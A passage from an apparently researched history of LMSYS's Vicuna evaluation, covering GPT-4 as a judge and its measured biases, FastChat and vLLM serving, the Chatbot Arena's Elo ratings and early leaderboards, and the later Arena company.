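On MT-Bench, Vicuna's score was now 80% of GPT-3.5's, even though this version had trained on the larger ShareGPT collection. LLaMA's fell from 74% to 33%, which shows how much a ratio depends on the test. Vicuna closed about 69% of the gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5 in the first test and about 71% on MT-Bench. The two tests differ too much for this similarity to mean much, but "about 70% of the way from LLaMA to ChatGPT" would have remained more accurate than "90% of ChatGPT's quality". On MMLU, Vicuna had closed only 22% of the gap.

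The gap between Vicuna and GPT-3.5 varied too much by subject for a single percentage to describe it well. Zheng and colleagues calculated how often each of six models won when GPT-4 or people compared their answers. Vicuna won 47.5% of its comparisons in the humanities and 18.0% in maths, while GPT-3.5 won 53.8% and 63.8%. When LMSYS presented the new scores, it acknowledged the gap between open and proprietary models and named extraction, coding and maths as weak areas for Vicuna. Human voters in the Arena had already put GPT-3.5 ahead, with an Elo rating of 1155 to Vicuna's 1083 in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023).

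### GPT-4 as a judge

Better questions would not help much if the judge was unreliable, so Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

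These figures are compatible with Wang's much lower 52.7%, because many of the pairs in the LMSYS study were easy to judge, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA, whereas Wang's team looked only at Vicuna against ChatGPT. Excluding ties, GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The original claim concerned closely matched models, so the headline figure of 85% overstates GPT-4's reliability in that comparison. The 85% also leaves out many of the hardest cases, because LMSYS counted inconsistent verdicts as ties.

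When voters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning. The voters found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things they had missed, or a fluent explanation may be persuasive whether or not it is right.

Zheng and colleagues measured several specific weaknesses:

- **Position.** On very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. The remedy was to run each comparison twice and declare a winner only if the same answer won both times. Three worked examples in the prompt raised consistency to 77.5%, but made each comparison four times as expensive.
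- **Length.** The researchers padded 23 answers by repeating the items of a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time, GPT-4 only 9%. This was a crude form of padding, however, and the first Vicuna test had explicitly asked GPT-4 to reward detail.
- **Self-preference.** GPT-4's own answers won about 10% more often with GPT-4 as the judge than with human judges. For Claude the difference was 25%, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers considered the data too limited to establish a bias. They also did not test whether GPT-4 favours models trained on ChatGPT's answers, which would have been more relevant to Vicuna.
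- **Maths.** GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. In one case it copied an incorrect total for a simple shopping bill, although it could work out the right total when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced the failures to six, and giving it a solution that it had worked out without seeing the other answers reduced them to three.

These remedies made GPT-4 a useful judge for quick comparisons, especially between models of clearly different quality. They did not validate the original 90% figure, and LMSYS did not try to defend it. The gap between open and closed models has since narrowed.

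## From the FastChat demo to Chatbot Arena

LMSYS opened a public demo of Vicuna on the day it announced the model. The demo ran on FastChat and soon supplied real questions and people to judge the answers, both of which the 80-question test had lacked.

### One request through FastChat

FastChat divides the work among web servers, model workers and a controller. The web servers produce the page visitors see. Each worker holds a model on one or more GPUs, and the controller keeps a list of the workers and their models.

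When a visitor asks Vicuna a question, the web server adds it to the conversation so far and requests the address of a Vicuna worker from the controller. If there are several, the controller picks the one with the shortest queue. The web server then sends the whole conversation directly to that worker, which returns the answer as it generates each token, so the visitor can start reading before the answer is complete. The worker doesn't have to store the conversation, because the web server keeps it and sends it again with the next question.

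This suited a group that depended on donated machines. To add a model, somebody started a worker on a spare GPU, and the worker registered itself with the controller once the model had loaded. At most, they then had to restart the web server for the model to appear on the page. A second worker with the same model shared the load. The GPUs could be in different places, and in the Vicuna post LMSYS described using machines from its own clusters and from several clouds, including cheap spot machines found by SkyPilot. Vicuna-13B normally took about 28 GB of GPU memory, but FastChat could compress it to fit on a smaller 16 GB card, with slightly worse answers.

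Losing a spot machine did little damage if another worker held the same model. Workers signaled regularly that they were still running, and the controller dropped any that stopped signaling. A visitor might lose the answer in progress but not the conversation, since the web server still had it and could send the next question to another worker. If only one worker held a model, that model was unavailable until somebody replaced the machine. The whole system also depended on the controller.

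### Why memory was the bottleneck

The first workers ran on a standard Hugging Face library, which could handle almost any open model but was slow. As traffic grew by as much as fivefold, the library ran into the same memory problem that had slowed the lab's 2022 demo.

To write each new token, a model needs intermediate results called keys and values for every earlier token in the conversation. The software stores them on the GPU to avoid recalculating them each time. For LLaMA-13B, they take up to 1.7 GB per conversation, according to Kwon and colleagues. On a GPU with 40 GB, Vicuna left about 12 GB free, enough for seven conversations of the maximum length.

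Most conversations were far shorter, but the software set aside space before the length of an answer was known, so it reserved too much. The million conversations from the LMSYS site described in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) averaged two turns, with 70 tokens per question and 215 per answer, or roughly 570 tokens in total. A conversation of that length fills only 28% of the space needed for Vicuna's maximum of 2,048 tokens. This agrees well with Kwon and colleagues, who found that existing systems wasted 60% to 80% of this memory.

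vLLM divides the memory into small blocks, each with room for a fixed number of tokens, and assigns them one at a time as the answer grows. A table records the location of each block, so a conversation's blocks don't have to sit next to each other. Only the last block can be partly empty, which keeps the waste below 4%. By the same rough arithmetic, about 25 average conversations now fitted where seven had before. A GPU can work on all of them together, and since it has to read through the model's weights for every step anyway, the extra conversations cost little more time.

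Hao Zhang connected vLLM to FastChat, and LMSYS began serving its most popular models this way in mid-April 2023, two months before vLLM's public release. In an early internal test, the new backend handled up to 30 times as many requests as the original in the same time. In practice, LMSYS needed half as many GPUs for the same traffic, a much smaller gain but still a large one for a university group. The gain may have been smaller partly because every model occupies at least one GPU, however few people use it.

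By June vLLM was handling an average of 30,000 requests a day, with a peak of 60,000. Kwon and colleagues also wrote that LMSYS had served Vicuna to "millions of users", which is hard to believe. At 30,000 a day, vLLM would have handled about two million requests since mid-April, and the million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, collected from April to August, came from only 210,000 IP addresses.

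The new backend arrived about a week before the Arena, where every question needs two answers.

### From one model to anonymous votes

Chiang told Latent Space that the Arena grew out of the Vicuna demo in small steps. New fine-tuned models were coming out almost every week, and LMSYS added a few to its site. The group then noticed people needed a way to compare them, so it built a page that showed two models side by side. Finally, it hid the models' names and asked visitors to vote. "So the community decides which one is better, not us", Chiang said.

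The software's history broadly supports this. LMSYS's *Releases · lm-sys/FastChat* introduces the Arena in version 0.2.3 as a place to compare open models side by side and lists eight of them, including Vicuna, Alpaca and LLaMA. Version 0.2.9 added Claude and Google's Bard.

The site kept all three ways of chatting. A visitor could talk to one model, choose two to compare, or enter a "battle" between two anonymous models. In a battle, the visitor typed a question, read both answers and either continued the conversation or voted. The models' names appeared only after the vote. LMSYS did not count votes between named models in its rankings. The site was free and required no registration.

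Plain chat was much more popular than voting. Vicuna-13B, the default model, accounted for 490,712 of the million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, whereas the collection of Arena votes that LMSYS published that July had 33,000. Angelopoulos defended giving free answers to people who never voted, arguing that some of them would try a battle later. Most voters were enthusiasts, and Chiang estimated that 20% to 30% of the site's questions were about programming. Angelopoulos did not claim that the voters were typical, saying, "We represent the people that come and vote."

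### What LMSYS wanted from a ranking

LMSYS set out its reasons in the Arena's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023). It wanted a ranking with three properties:

- **Scalability.** The system should handle many models, even without enough data on every possible pair.
- **Incrementality.** It should be able to rate a new model after relatively few comparisons.
- **Unique order.** For any two models, it should show which ranks higher or that they are tied.

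LMSYS admitted that its GPT-4 test of Vicuna did not provide scalable or incremental ratings. The test had compared Vicuna with four other models but had not compared those four with one another. Comparing all 36 pairs of nine models on 80 questions would take 2,880 GPT-4 verdicts. For the 17 models that LMSYS ranked by late May, it would take 10,880. LMSYS also could not rank models by their existing totals, because GPT-4 had given Vicuna different totals against different opponents.

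These objections concern how LMSYS added up the marks, and they don't rule out GPT-4 as a judge. The QLoRA paper calculated a proper ranking from GPT-4's verdicts that same month. Chiang gave Latent Space a better reason for using people. A request for a story or an email has no correct answer to check against, and the group did not know how to automate judging such open-ended tasks. People also find it easier to choose between two answers than to mark one, which is why Arena users choose.

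### How the Elo ratings work

The Arena turned votes into Elo ratings. The formula for the probability that one model will beat another is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

In the first table, Vicuna had 1169 points and Koala, another chatbot from Berkeley, had 1082. For this 87-point lead, the formula gives Vicuna an expected win rate against Koala of 1 / (1 + 10^(−87/400)) = 1 / 1.61, or about 62%. Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated model 91%.

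After each battle, the system adjusts both ratings:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, while K sets how far one battle can move a rating. If K is 4, Vicuna gains 1.5 points for beating Koala and loses 2.5 for losing to it, and Koala's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. An unexpected result changes the ratings more than an expected one. A new model can get a rating without meeting every other model, because beating a strong opponent is evidence that it would also beat weaker ones.

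A drawback of this method is that the final ratings depend partly on the order in which the votes arrive. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that by 2024 the Arena was instead using logistic regression, which finds the scores that best fit all the votes together.

### The first tables

The first table covered 24 April to 1 May 2023 and used 4,700 votes on nine open models. Vicuna came first. LMSYS published new tables on 10 May, with 13,000 votes, and on 25 May, with 27,000. The comparison below leaves out four models that joined after the first table.

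| Model | Votes to 1 May | Votes to 8 May | Votes to 22 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 1274 | 1225 |
| Claude-v1 | – | 1224 | 1195 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | – | 1155 | 1143 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1169 | 1083 | 1054 |
| PaLM 2 | – | – | 1042 |
| Koala-13B | 1082 | 1022 | 980 |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 951 | 902 | 941 |
| Alpaca-13B | 1008 | 904 | 937 |
| OpenAssistant-12B | 1065 | 928 | 921 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 985 | 918 | 921 |
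| StableLM-7B | 858 | 906 | 882 |
| Dolly-12B | 944 | 863 | 866 |
| LLaMA-13B | 932 | 826 | 854 |

Vicuna's rating could fall from 1169 to 1054 without the model getting worse, because strong newcomers pull the other ratings down. Every point one model gains is lost by another, and the ratings in each full table average almost exactly 1000. Vicuna's lead over Koala changed much less, from 87 points to 61 and then 74.

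Further down, the first table was unreliable. OpenAssistant started third, then lost 137 points in a week. StableLM started last but overtook Alpaca within a week. Such changes are unsurprising with 4,700 votes spread unevenly over 36 pairs of models.

In the launch post, LMSYS said the ratings predicted actual win rates "relatively well". A week later, they were less accurate for GPT-4, whose 119-point lead over GPT-3.5 implied a win rate of about 67% against it. LMSYS reported 79%, excluding ties. Ties probably explain part of the difference, since each one counts as half a win and brings the two ratings closer.

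### LMSYS puts its own model first

LMSYS built the Arena, chose which models competed and then announced that its own chatbot had won. At first it also favoured pairings it expected to be strong, based on its own earlier tests, and only later chose pairs at random. Many early visitors had presumably come to the site for Vicuna.

Still, there is little reason to suspect that LMSYS rigged the result. Voters saw the models' names only after voting, and Elo accounts for opponents' strength, so uneven pairings matter less than they would in a simple count of wins. LMSYS also published the votes and its calculations, so outsiders could check the ratings. It withheld the conversations because of concerns about privacy and toxic content, so nobody else could check whether the questions suited Vicuna. The questions may well have suited it, because Vicuna was trained on conversations that ChatGPT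 enthusiasts chose to share, and the Arena's visitors were probably similar people.

The more important weakness was that every model in the first table was open, so first place showed only that voters preferred Vicuna to eight other open models, one of which, FastChat-T5, was also from LMSYS. By the time LMSYS published the table, it had already added GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude to the Arena, which a group mainly interested in promoting Vicuna would have had good reason to avoid. On 10 May Vicuna was fourth, 72 points behind GPT-3.5, a gap that implies GPT-3.5 would win about 60% of their battles. GPT-4 won 82% of its battles with Vicuna, excluding ties. By 25 May Vicuna was fifth and 89 points behind GPT-3.5, which implies a win rate of about 63% for GPT-3.5. LMSYS called the gap between proprietary and open models "substantial".

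Vicuna's narrow lead over Google's PaLM 2 is more doubtful. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) put Vicuna 12 points ahead, although PaLM 2 had won 53% of their direct battles. PaLM 2 did comparatively well against the strongest models but lost too often to weak ones, partly because it refused to answer many questions. A ranking that puts all models in a single order cannot show that kind of pattern.

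LMSYS also admitted that casual users tend to mark down a refusal more than a subtle mistake, and that ordinary voters struggle to judge difficult questions. The human voters who replaced GPT-4 could therefore still miss confident errors, as Gudibande's group had found with crowd workers. But LMSYS no longer controlled the questions or the verdicts, which made the new ranking much more credible than the 90% claim.

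### Dates and credit

The Arena's launch can plausibly be dated to 24 April 2023, when it opened, or to 3 May, when LMSYS announced it. The earliest votes in the first table date from 24 April, and the announcement described the site as about a week old.

Zheng and Sheng were joint first authors of that post, followed by Chiang, Zhang, Gonzalez and Stoica. LMSYS named the same people as the main contributors to the 10 May update, except for Chiang, whom it thanked for feedback. Angelopoulos joined a couple of months in to work on the statistics. User numbers had fallen after the launch, and Angelopoulos remembered that at some point the project "did not look promising".

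Chiang and Angelopoulos were leading the Arena by late 2024, and the company that now runs it lists them and Stoica as its founders. That list is accurate for the company but misleading as a history of the website. Judging by the launch post, Zheng and Sheng deserve at least as much credit as Chiang for starting the Arena, while Angelopoulos helped make an existing project more rigorous.

### Two organisations

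LMSYS became a non-profit legal entity in September 2024, the same month the Arena moved to its own web address as LMArena. In April 2025 the Arena's team formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc. Some members had just finished at Berkeley and wanted to keep working on the project, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). The team promised that the leaderboard would never favour any provider, but had not yet decided how to make money. Angelopoulos later said in *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, a second interview with Latent Space, that the Arena could only have grown by becoming a company. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had given the project grants and set up a legal entity for it before the team committed to starting a company.

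The company shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By June, its paid evaluation service had annualized revenue of $100 million, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October, the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), and released an index of how far AI systems depart from human values in real use.

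LMSYS kept to open-source work. It now describes the Arena as a "graduated" project, though its *Projects* page still lists the Arena. LMSYS's best-known current software is SGLang, a fast serving engine for language models and models that also process images. Zheng and Sheng both worked on SGLang after the Arena. LMSYS relies on donations of money, computers and cloud credits from supporters including NVIDIA, AMD, Google Cloud and MBZUAI. In 2026 it awarded its first doctoral fellowship, worth up to $50,000, to Will Lin, whom Hao Zhang supervises at UC San Diego.
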